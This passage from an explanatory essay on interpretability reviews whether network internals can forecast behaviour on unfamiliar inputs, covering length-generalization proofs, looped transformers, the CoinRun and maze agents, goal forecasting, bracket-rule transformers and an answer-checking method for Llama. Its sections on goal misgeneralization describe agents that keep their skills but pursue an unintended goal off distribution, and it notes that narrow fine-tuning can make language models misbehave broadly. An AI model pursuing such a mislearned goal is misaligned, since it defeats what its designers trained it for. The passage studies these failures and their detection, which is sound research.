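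The idea behind the proof is more useful. A long input creates no new difficulty if some short input has nearly the same effect inside the model. For example, a model that only compares how often each letter occurs will treat 7,000 a's and 3,000 b's much like 7 a's and 3 b's, so correct behavior on the short string carries over to the long one.

In the sorting study, the model failed on lists of 256 numbers after training that lacked the right short lists. A list of 16 consecutive numbers is as crowded as a list of 256, but random sampling would almost never produce one. A researcher who understood the role of gaps between numbers could have tested the model on such lists and anticipated the failure at 256 without running a list longer than 16.

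For more complex models, there may be no general guarantee. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program, even if the programs have only two layers. As *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) explains, the required length grows faster with the size of the program than any computable function. Yang and colleagues found a computable bound for transformers that do all their calculations at a fixed precision, but it grows exponentially.

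These results concern the worst case among all programs of a given size, so perfect scores on short inputs can't guarantee correct answers on longer ones for C-RASP tasks in general. But a researcher who has worked out which algorithm a particular model uses may still be able to predict what that algorithm does on longer inputs.

### Models that repeat their layers

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. Writing out the intermediate steps gets around this limit but makes the text longer. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to judge whether logical statements are true, either directly or after writing a proof, and tested them on statements that needed longer proofs than those in training. Writing a proof helped on varied statements with fairly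 short proofs. On a narrow set of statements with very long proofs, it lowered the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters by as much as 50 percentage points, and failure to finish the proof was a serious problem. The paper did not examine the models' mechanisms, so attention that thins out is only one possible cause.

A *looped transformer* instead applies the same layers repeatedly before it answers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) used this design on tasks such as addition and parity, with more loops for harder problems. A model that learns one step correctly might seem able to repeat it as often as necessary.

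*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) tested this with chains of relations. The model gets a starting entity and a list of relations, such as "mother" and then "employer", and must name the entity at the end of the chain. Training inputs had at most 12 tokens. In one of the paper's two designs, the model keeps the current entity at the final position. On each loop it attends to the next relation and updates the entity.

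This mechanism continued to work beyond the training length. On 15-token inputs, the researchers could read the correct entity from the final position after every step. They also found a direction in the activations that marks a relation as not yet used. They estimated it from positions 5 to 11 and tested it at position 14 of 20-token inputs. When they replaced the relation's activations with those it has after use, the model took the correct step only 9.4 percent of the time. Adding the direction raised this to 93.8 percent, the same as without any intervention, while adding a random direction had no effect.

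On still longer inputs, the mechanism broke down. With 30 tokens, the model took the correct step only 5.5 percent of the time at positions 12 to 19. When the researchers copied in the final position's activations from a run on just the first 20 tokens, its accuracy rose to 83.6 percent. The strength of the signal for unused relations also stayed near 28 only up to position 15, then fell to 16.1 by position 21 and 9.1 by position 23. Measurements taken only at the training lengths would not have shown this decline. The account correctly described the step the model repeats, but not how many times the model could repeat it.

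Small errors also add up, because these models rarely recover from a mistake. If each step has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, a chain of 30 steps is correct 74 percent of the time and a chain of 100 steps only 37 percent.

A looped model may answer long inputs correctly without carrying out the intended steps. In another task, each step multiplies the previous result by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the multiplier is 10, only the previous result's remainder after division by 5 matters, so the model can discard the rest. Liang and colleagues found models that answered long inputs of this kind correctly although most of the earlier results were barely detectable in their activations. When the divisor was prime, which leaves much less room for such shortcuts, the models usually failed to generalize.

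*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri et al., 2026) presents a looped transformer designed to avoid the gradual decay by making each step exact. The smallest model has 280 parameters and evaluates formulas made of "and", "or" and "not". On each loop, it finds the most deeply nested brackets and replaces their contents with "true" or "false". The result is exactly one of these values, so it doesn't drift as the loops continue. Ito and colleagues proved that, with hand-set weights, the model correctly evaluates formulas of any depth.

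They then trained models of this design from random starting weights on formulas with one or two levels of nesting. The models that learned the task, 9 out of 10, solved every test problem with 3 to 30 levels. Ordinary looped transformers with the same training dropped to between 50 and 61 percent at three levels, where guessing would give 50. (The transformers trained on nested brackets by Friedman and colleagues declined more gently beyond their training depth, but they only had to match brackets.)

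The proof requires formulas with complete brackets, in which the order of terms inside a bracket does not matter, and a model that uses all-or-nothing attention and exact values in place of softmax and continuous activations. It applies to the weights that the researchers set by hand. The trained models learned the same rule for finding the deepest brackets, but their attention weights often differed, so the evidence for them is their perfect test results. An ordinary language model uses softmax and continuous activations and reads text without complete brackets, so the proof does not show how far such a model could repeat a step.

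## Would looking inside have revealed that an agent had learned the wrong goal?

When a sorting model fails on a long list, the mistake is obvious from its output, but other failures off distribution look more like skill. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an *agent* takes actions in an environment and receives a reward when it achieves what its designers want. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. If something else always coincided with the reward, the agent may have become good at bringing that about instead.

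*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. An agent with this problem keeps its abilities off distribution but uses them to pursue something other than what earned it rewards in training. Its "goal" here means the outcome that its actions reliably bring about, and no single part of the network has to represent it.

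One of their examples is a video game, and another team had interpreted an agent that plays it before anyone noticed the problem. We can therefore compare what that team found inside the agent with what the agent later did.

### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps from left to right, past buzzsaws, enemies and pits of lava, to a coin at the end of the level. A generator builds every level from scratch, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network on the game for about two billion time steps and then studied how it worked. The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200.

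At each step, the network receives the current screen and produces two outputs. The *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent draws its next move from these probabilities. The *value estimate* is a prediction of future reward. The coin was the only reward, so the value estimate was roughly the chance of finishing the level. Training uses the value estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, but the trained agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

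The researchers reduced a middle layer's activations to a small number of features, then used *attribution* to calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the value estimate on a given screen. One feature responded to coins and raised the estimate. The features also explained some odd changes in the estimate. It once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

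To test their account, the researchers edited the weights by hand so that the network would stop responding to one type of hazard. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Edited to ignore buzzsaws | Edited to ignore enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
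| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |

Each edit made the agent much worse at avoiding the chosen hazard and had little effect on the rest. (Enemies can turn around, which may explain the rise in the last row.) The buzzsaw edit was incomplete, though. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit a buzzsaw in 32 percent of levels, so the network must have had other ways of detecting visible buzzsaws that the edit didn't remove.

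This careful work included causal tests, which many studies lack. But both edits concerned hazards, so neither tested whether the coin feature affected the agent's behavior.

### Moving the coin

Langosco's team trained its own agents on a newer version of the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the hazards and ran to the end of the level, usually passing the coin on the way. Langosco's team also tested the 2020 team's published agent, which did the same.

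The 2020 team had noticed that interpretable features tended to appear in agents trained on many different levels. Agents trained on 100 levels had features that were hard to interpret and completed only 62 to 64 percent of new levels. Agents trained on 100,000 levels had mostly interpretable features and completed over 99 percent. Interpretable features were therefore a sign that an agent could handle new layouts, but they did not reveal the problem with the coin's position, which had never varied in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced this problem.

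They also examined the agent's policy and its value estimate separately. In 950 images from different stages of a level, the value estimate was much higher at the end than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. They then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the value estimate had learned to predict a reward beside the wall. Even a perfect understanding of the value estimate would therefore have led to the wrong prediction of what the agent does there.

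The coin did slightly affect behavior. The researchers calculated how often an agent that can't see the coin would run into it anyway. Even agents that had only ever found the coin at the end missed it less often than such an agent would.

### How a coin can matter in training and not elsewhere

Part of the explanation is that the 2020 finding about the coin concerned the value estimate, which does not choose the actions. But this doesn't explain why the coin seemed to affect the value estimate in one analysis and not in the other. That is probably because the coin and the wall always appeared together.

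Let c be 1 if a coin is on the screen and 0 if not, and let w be the same for the wall at the end. Here are four simple rules for a value estimate:

| Rule | Coin and wall | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (c + w) / 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c × w | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In training, c and w are either both 1 or both 0, so all four rules give the same values. Attribution can tell some of them apart, since the coin gets no credit under the second rule. But it can't separate the first rule from the last, because the coin gets full credit under both. Under the last rule, a small change in c changes the result by w times as much, so the coin has its full effect next to the wall and no effect anywhere else. If the agent had learned that rule, "the coin raises the value estimate" would be true on every training level but false once the coin was moved away from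 the wall.

The real network is more complicated, but there are hints of something similar. The yellow-brown shape that the 2020 agent mistook for a coin was next to a wall. When Langosco's team put the coin in other places and ran the 2020 attribution tools on that agent, the tools generally no longer attributed anything to the coin.

One of the researchers behind the 2020 analysis agreed that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but pointed out problems with this follow-up. The published agent had learned on the original version of the game, which displays the character's speed as two gray squares in a corner of the screen. The version with the moved coin doesn't have these squares, so the new screens differed more from the training screens than Langosco's team had realized. The team had also used the new screens both to select the most important features and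 to calculate how much credit each one got. A coin feature might still have raised the value estimate a little but been too weak for the method to select. Selecting the features on ordinary levels would have avoided this.

The same researcher noted that if the coin feature does get less credit, the early layers might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers might make less use of that response. The researcher suspected a mixture of the two. The comparison of 950 images avoids the problem of selecting features because it changes only what is on the screen, but it used the second team's own agents. So it's clear what the 2020 agent did when the coin moved, but less clear why.

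### When training leaves the goal open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) generalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under all the training conditions. An environment where the coin is always at the end of the level is ambiguous between "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

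They then consider a training method that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges substantially from it elsewhere, this method may produce an agent that competently pursues the other goal off distribution. This is unsurprising given the assumption. Real training methods favor some of these agents over others. For example, the CoinRun agents consistently learned to go right rather than to look for coins. The result shows that perfect behavior in training can't rule out the wrong goal, but not how likely the wrong goal is.

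Patching activations between training screens has the same limitation as observing the agent's behavior on them, because every screen has both the coin and the wall or neither. Patching can separate the two only if the researcher knows which activations carry each one and replaces just those. Editing the weights could also separate them. If the 2020 team had edited its agent to ignore coins, as it did with buzzsaws, and the agent had still finished as many levels, that would have suggested that the agent didn't need to see the coin. This test would have required only ordinary levels. It wouldn't have been conclusive, because the network might have had a second way of detecting coins. Someone would also first have had to suspect that the coin's position mattered, and moving the coin would then have been an easier test.

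### The mouse and the cheese

Langosco's team also trained agents to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the corner, and sometimes reaches neither. A forecaster therefore has to predict which it will do in a particular maze.

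About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at them, the researchers found eleven in which the high activations follow the cheese when it moves. They tested these channels by patching in activations from other mazes and checking the mouse's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly through the position of the cheese, though not entirely. (We wouldn't expect 100 percent in the first case, since moving the cheese doesn't always change which way to turn.)

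In mazes without cheese, the researchers could also steer the mouse by raising a single activation in one channel, which often sent it toward the corresponding square. They scored how readily the mouse took the path to each square, and the average was 0.65 with one channel and 0.70 with all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking parts that they hadn't found.

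This steering was less effective for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Similarly, the mouse is more likely to go for real cheese when the cheese is near that corner. So editing the network's internals with no cheese in the maze gave some indication of what the mouse would do with cheese in unfamiliar places. But the researchers had found the channels by moving the cheese around the whole maze. On training mazes alone, they would have seen the activations follow the cheese only within the corner region.

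Other edits had less predictable results. The researchers took the difference between the activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding that one drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. The eleven channels also may not represent a goal at all. They may only represent the cheese's location, which the network would need whether or not the mouse went there.

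A later analysis of the same network looked at its last convolutional layer, close to its output. When one channel there was highly active and the mouse was at a fork, the mouse went right 98 percent of the time, both in mazes like those in training and in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Going right always led toward the cheese in the training-like mazes, but in the others it did so only about a third of the time and otherwise led to the corner. Someone who had studied the channel only on training mazes could reasonably have labeled it "the cheese is to the right", but only "go right" still described the channel after the cheese moved. Here, it was safer to label a part of the network by its effect on the output than by what it usually coincided with in the input.

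### Forecasting the mouse's choice

Mini and colleagues also tried to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They kept only mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and removed those with the cheese in its training region. From the remaining 5,000 or so, they fitted a logistic regression with three measurements:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
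- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese

On mazes left out of the fit, the regression correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4 percent of the time. The mouse reaches the cheese in 71.4 percent of such mazes, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be wrong 28.6 percent of the time. The regression removes a bit more than a third of those errors.

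This does forecast the agent's behavior in each new maze, but it didn't use the network's internals. Fitting it also required first watching the same agent in thousands of off-distribution mazes, so someone with only training mazes could not have done it.

### What the researchers had predicted

Members of the maze team wrote down predictions during the project, so some of them can be checked. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project and writes online as TurnTrout, also invited readers to make their own predictions before the team published its findings, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. The questionnaire described the network and its training but not the results.

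The team's own predictions have a mixed record. According to its first write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team correctly predicted that the straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the agent's behavior even after allowing for the number of steps. This wasn't obvious, because an agent that simply maximized its reward would respond only to the number of steps. The team based the prediction on *shard theory*, an informal theory that training gives an agent several goals, which become active in different situations.

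The team also expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese when the fork was far from the top-right corner, but the regression showed the opposite. A follow-up analysis by Peli, a member of the team, found that this effect was a statistical artifact. It also found strong evidence for two of the other three factors and only weak evidence for the third. The third appears to be straight-line distance, which the team had predicted would matter, judging by the order in which the write-up lists the factors. However, Mini and colleagues later reported that the effect of straight-line distance held after controlling for the number of steps, and that their findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen other maze agents.

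The team wrongly expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, so it dismissed mazes where the mouse went somewhere else as exceptions. It corrected this only late in the project. The most striking prediction from the internals was that moving the high activations in one channel would move the mouse. This doesn't count as a recorded success, because TurnTrout had a hunch that it would work but tried it before writing anything down.

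Two of the readers who answered the questionnaire expected the mouse to head for the top right unless it came close enough to the cheese. They were broadly right, but neither mentioned the distance between the cheese and the corner, which turned out to be the strongest factor. One of them had already talked with the team about its results. They disagreed more about the internals. Asked whether a researcher could steer the mouse to a range of squares in most mazes by editing a small share of the activations, one thought there was a 75 percent chance that this was impossible, and the other thought the chance was 7 percent.

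The readers had no mechanistic account of this agent. They reasoned from its training and architecture. One pointed out that a convolutional network processes every part of an image in the same way, so whatever it learned about approaching nearby cheese would probably work outside the corner too.

### Forecasting goals from training alone

Brown and Young (2026) made this kind of reasoning quantitative in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They did the work partly because further training on a narrow task can make language models misbehave broadly, but they used small agents that they could train by the hundred.

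Each agent learned to find an object with a certain color and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Some agents then trained with a different object, and in some cases the maze also contained a distractor that gave no reward. After training, Brown and Young put each of their 298 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Training did not determine which object an agent should choose in most of these pairs, but the choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used three quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a score. Leaving out near-ties, these scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

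Their forecasting method, *latent policy gradients*, doesn't use the agent's weights or activations. It represents an agent by ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It then uses these numbers to calculate a value for every object, and the agent is more likely to choose an object with a higher value. The method's 57 adjustable settings are the same for all the agents, and most of them determine a table of similarities between features.

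When an agent trains on object g without a distractor, the value of another object b changes by

K(b, g) / K(g, g)

times as much as the value of g itself. Here K adds up the similarities between each feature of one object and each feature of the other. Take an agent that trains on a red cross. In the fitted table, the similarity of "cross" with itself is 8.88, that of "red" with itself is 4.52, and that of "red" with "cross" is −0.41, so K(g, g) is 8.88 + 4.52 − 0.82, or about 12.6. The same calculation gives 7.9 for a blue cross and 3.1 for a red ring. The blue cross therefore gains 63 percent as much value as the red cross, and the red ring only 25 percent. The method predicts that the agent will choose the blue cross over the red ring.

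Over all the agents, the method picked the object that the agent reached more often in 87.7 percent of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. On a measure that ignores mazes where the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.0 percent. Both figures come from the data that Brown and Young used to fit the method. For agents left out of the fit, they report only the average divergence between predicted and actual choices:

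| Forecast | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Latent policy gradients, considering only the last stage of training | 0.207 |
| Latent policy gradients, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 |

The full method did almost as well on new agents as on the fitted data, where its divergence was 0.151, so its accuracy on new agents is probably similar too. It also worked, though less well, when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and used it on agents with two, with a divergence of 0.185 compared with 0.378 for predicting equal chances. The version that considers only the last stage did poorly, which is consistent with another of their findings, that what an agent first learned to pursue still influenced its choices after it had trained on something else.

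These accuracy figures aren't comparable with the 82.4 percent for the mouse, because the tasks and baselines differ. The forecasts also need different evidence. Mini and colleagues had to watch one agent in thousands of unfamiliar mazes to predict what it would do in other mazes. Brown and Young could predict the choices of an agent they had never run, but only after watching many similar agents off distribution.

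It is not clear how similar the agents have to be. In Brown and Young's experiments, shape generally influenced the choice more than color, which they attribute to a known tendency of convolutional networks. But Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their maze experiments, which also used a convolutional network and the same training algorithm. They trained an agent to go to a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem, which matched only in color, 89 percent of the time.

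## How well do direct attempts to forecast off-distribution behavior from internals work?

Brown and Young forecast agents' choices from their training history, and the maze team forecast the mouse's choices from the layout of each maze, but neither used the network's internals. Li and colleagues point out that researchers who study internals usually test their accounts by predicting the effect of an intervention, such as an ablation, and rarely by predicting outputs on unfamiliar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

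Two studies have predicted off-distribution behavior from models' internals and measured how good the predictions were. Li and colleagues forecast which rule each of several hundred small models would follow. Huang and colleagues used a run-time check on a single language model to judge whether each answer was correct.

### Counting brackets or matching them

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets. Two rules fitted the training data. Under the *counting* rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The *nesting* rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as you read from the left.

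| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Accept | Accept | Training |
|)((( | Reject | Reject | Training |
|)( | Accept | Reject | Only in the off-distribution test |

The last string has two opening and two closing brackets, but its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. Training never included strings like this, so a model could get every training string right with either rule. The researchers then ran each model on 1,000 such strings. A model that counts brackets should accept them all, while one that checks nesting should accept none.

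The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, starting weights, order of training data, and whether training gradually shrank their weights (*weight decay*). All of them classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, 66 models accepted every one, three rejected every one, and another 25 rejected at least 90 percent. Many others fell in between.

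Eighteen models instead accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They can't have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the unacceptable ones and would have scored only about 75 percent. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. Many other one-layer models seemed to follow the same rule for a time early in training. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that the rule is left over from that stage, and that the 18 models learned to override it on familiar strings but not on new ones. They didn't isolate the parts responsible, but if they are right, these models contain a dormant component that arose without anyone building it in.

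### Forecasting the rule from attention

The models gave their answer at a marker after the end of the string, so Li and colleagues measured each head's attention from that marker. They called a position a *violation* if the closing brackets up to and including it outnumbered the opening ones. In `())(((`, only the third position is a violation. A head counted as tracking violations on a string if it gave every violation more attention than any other position, or gave every violation less. They called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

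Counting doesn't require locating the violations, so a hierarchical head suggests that a model nests rather than only counts. This forecast requires only familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. But only 68 percent of the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head. The others apparently nested in a way that this attention test couldn't detect, which earlier theoretical work had shown to be possible.

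Li and colleagues also used *AUC-ROC* to compare this forecast with others. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model scores higher than a randomly chosen model that doesn't nest. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Evidence used for the forecast | New models, known training settings | New models, unknown training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
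| Fifteen numbers that summarize its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Only its number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the last column, the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay. Part of the drop in the first two rows probably comes from a harder comparison rather than a weaker link between heads and rules. One-layer models never have hierarchical heads and never nest, so they are easy to rank below nesting models from other settings. The last column excludes these easy comparisons because it compares only models that share a setting.

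Someone who had already seen how models with the same settings turned out would therefore have made better predictions without examining their internals. When the settings were new, the internals gave a modest advantage over guessing.

### Heads that predicted nesting and worked against it

Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. *Violation-detecting* heads always attended more to violations. *Sign-matching* heads attended to violations if the string's last position was one, and to the other positions if it wasn't. For example, `())(((` ends with more brackets opened than closed, so its last position isn't a violation, and a sign-matching head would attend to every position except the third, which is. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81 percent had only the sign-matching type.

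Every new string ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last position is never a violation. A sign-matching head should therefore attend to the positions that are not violations. But of the heads that fit the sign-matching description on at least 80 percent of the relevant familiar strings, 25 percent consistently favored the violations on new ones.

The researchers next ablated the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. As one would expect, this made models nest less if their heads detected violations on the new strings, but it made models nest more if their heads were sign-matching on those strings. The sign-matching heads therefore indicated that a model had learned to nest, even though they pushed its answers away from nesting. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern gave the same result, as did ablating one head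 at a time. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are remnants of early training, because weight decay made them more common.

This contrast depends on sorting the heads by what they do on the new strings. When the researchers sorted them by behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting, perhaps because some of the sign-matching heads were the ones that switched. A forecaster who had only familiar strings could not have told which heads would work against the rule.

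Ablating heads on familiar strings wouldn't have helped much in predicting behavior on new ones either. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, and the effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model make up for the lost attention on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence that a part doesn't matter.

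### From statements to questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 larger transformers (about 19 million parameters each) that turned English statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the right output is "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because these were the same word in the training sentences. The two rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

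This time the researchers looked in the first three layers for heads that attended to the main auxiliary just before the question began. They found at least one in 59 of the 79 models. About 76 percent of these 59 mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, accounting for 85 percent of all the models that did. By these figures, about 53 of the 79 models mostly followed the rule, including roughly 40 percent of those without the head. The head is therefore informative, but predicting the main-clause rule for every model would have been right 67 percent of the time. The AUC-ROC was 0.76.

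The label "main auxiliary" also goes beyond the evidence from familiar sentences. The main auxiliary always comes first in those sentences, so a head that attends to the *first* auxiliary would pass the same test. This may be one reason the forecast was less precise than the one for brackets.

Ablating these heads changed the models' behavior on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads neither supported the rule nor worked against it. Li and colleagues therefore take the bracket models to show only that a reversal can happen, not that it happens generally.

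### Checking one answer at a time

Huang and colleagues asked when to trust an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For PriceTag, earlier research had found that a similar model does check the two bounds separately. Counterfactual simulation tests whether the model arrived at a new answer in this way:

1. Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
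2. Use distributed alignment search to find the activations that carry the result of each check. In this model they were at the item's price, in layers 8 to 10 for the lower bound and layers 11 and 12 for the upper bound.
3. Run the model on the new prompt. Suppose the range is 4 to 9 lira, the item costs 6 lira and the model answers yes. If it used the usual algorithm, both checks must have come out true.
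4. Take a familiar prompt in which the price is too low, such as an item at 2 dollars and a range of 3 to 8. The model answers no because the lower-bound check fails. Replace the activations for that check with the ones from the lira prompt. If they carry a clear "true", the answer should change to yes.
5. Do the same for the upper bound, using a familiar prompt in which the price is too high.
6. Repeat this with many familiar prompts. The score is the share of runs that give the answer the algorithm implies.

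Inserting the activations into many different prompts tests whether their effect depends on the rest of the prompt. If the lira activations produce the expected answer in only some of those prompts, the model probably didn't compute the usual result in a form that its later layers can use.

The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer to the lira prompt, but the method can miss some errors because it tests how the model reached its answer. If the model misread a price of 16 lira as 6 and then compared it in the usual way, both sets of activations would carry a clear "true", and the wrong answer would get a high score.

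### How well the check worked

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, each with two shifts. They chose shifts that lowered the model's accuracy. They didn't know whether Llama's training text had included similar prompts, so some shifts may not be strictly off distribution. Here AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

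For comparison, they also scored answers using the model's *confidence* (the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer) and *probes*. A probe is a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations, commonly those at the last token of the prompt. The table shows six of the ten shifts and uses the best of four ways of calculating confidence.

| Task and shift | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe on the last token |
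|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, with lira signs | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Finding the name that isn't repeated, with Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Naming a city's country, after two examples from Suriname | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, with a misleading extra option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter, with longer passages | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
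| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter, with a reworded question | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 shifts. Its advantage was largest on the first two tasks in the table, whose mechanisms researchers know well. (The second is a version of the indirect-object task.)

Tests on familiar inputs can be misleading. On familiar PriceTag prompts, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. With lira signs, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation to 0.856. Many activations predicted correctness well on familiar prompts, but few still did after a shift, and those were largely the activations that affected the answer.

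Confidence also became less useful as the task got harder. In the city task, the researchers varied the country of the two example cities. The model's accuracy was 89 percent with examples from Vietnam and 72 percent with examples from Suriname. One standard confidence measure scored 0.933 with the Vietnam examples and 0.739 with the Suriname examples, while counterfactual simulation scored about 0.93 with both.

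Counterfactual simulation worked less well where researchers knew only part of the mechanism. The exam questions cover 57 subjects, including abstract algebra and international law. The researchers' account includes only what the questions share, that the model must select one of the listed options, and not how the model works out which option is right. On familiar questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785). In the Harry Potter task, the model is told to pretend it doesn't know the books, and the account is a single variable for whether it refuses. Confidence did clearly better there when the passages were longer. When the question was reworded, counterfactual simulation led by less than the variation between repeated runs.

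The results also depend on how answers are scored. The 0.856 for lira prices comes from a version that extracts the "yes" or "no" from the model's answer. A simpler version, which compares the words of the answer one by one, scored 0.624, no better than confidence. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each answer requires many extra runs of the model.

Even a score of 0.856 would produce many false alarms. With lira signs, the model is right 91 percent of the time, so 1,000 answers would include about 90 wrong ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff could catch about 77 percent of the wrong answers (69) while also flagging 23 percent of the right ones (209), so only a quarter of its warnings would be correct. This might be good enough for choosing which answers a person should review, but not for blocking answers automatically.

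### Does a predictive feature have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model actually uses can reliably predict what it will do. Li and colleagues found features that predicted a model's rule even though the model didn't rely on them, and in some cases the features worked against it. These conclusions answer different questions, so they need not conflict.

Li and colleagues compared models to find out which rule each had learned. A head that plays no part in nesting can still help identify the rule if training tends to produce the two together. Huang and colleagues instead compared inputs to a single model, which has the same heads for every input, so they needed activations that change when the model stops using its usual solution. An activation that doesn't affect the answer may change at the same time on familiar prompts, but it won't necessarily do so on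 unfamiliar ones.

Nor does an activation's causal role guarantee that it will predict correctness. Huang and colleagues found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

Li and colleagues defend their approach by appealing to *instrumentalism*, the view that scientific theories are tools for predicting observations and don't have to describe what is really there. On this view, "the model represents nesting" is a good hypothesis if it predicts the model's answers, even if nobody can find the parts of the model that do this. They point out that other sciences often rely on correlations, such as the link geneticists have found between red hair and how well painkillers work. Interventions can also mislead. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate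 a tumor-suppressing protein, so the surviving cells are often ones in which that protein is defective, and this distorts studies of cancer genes.

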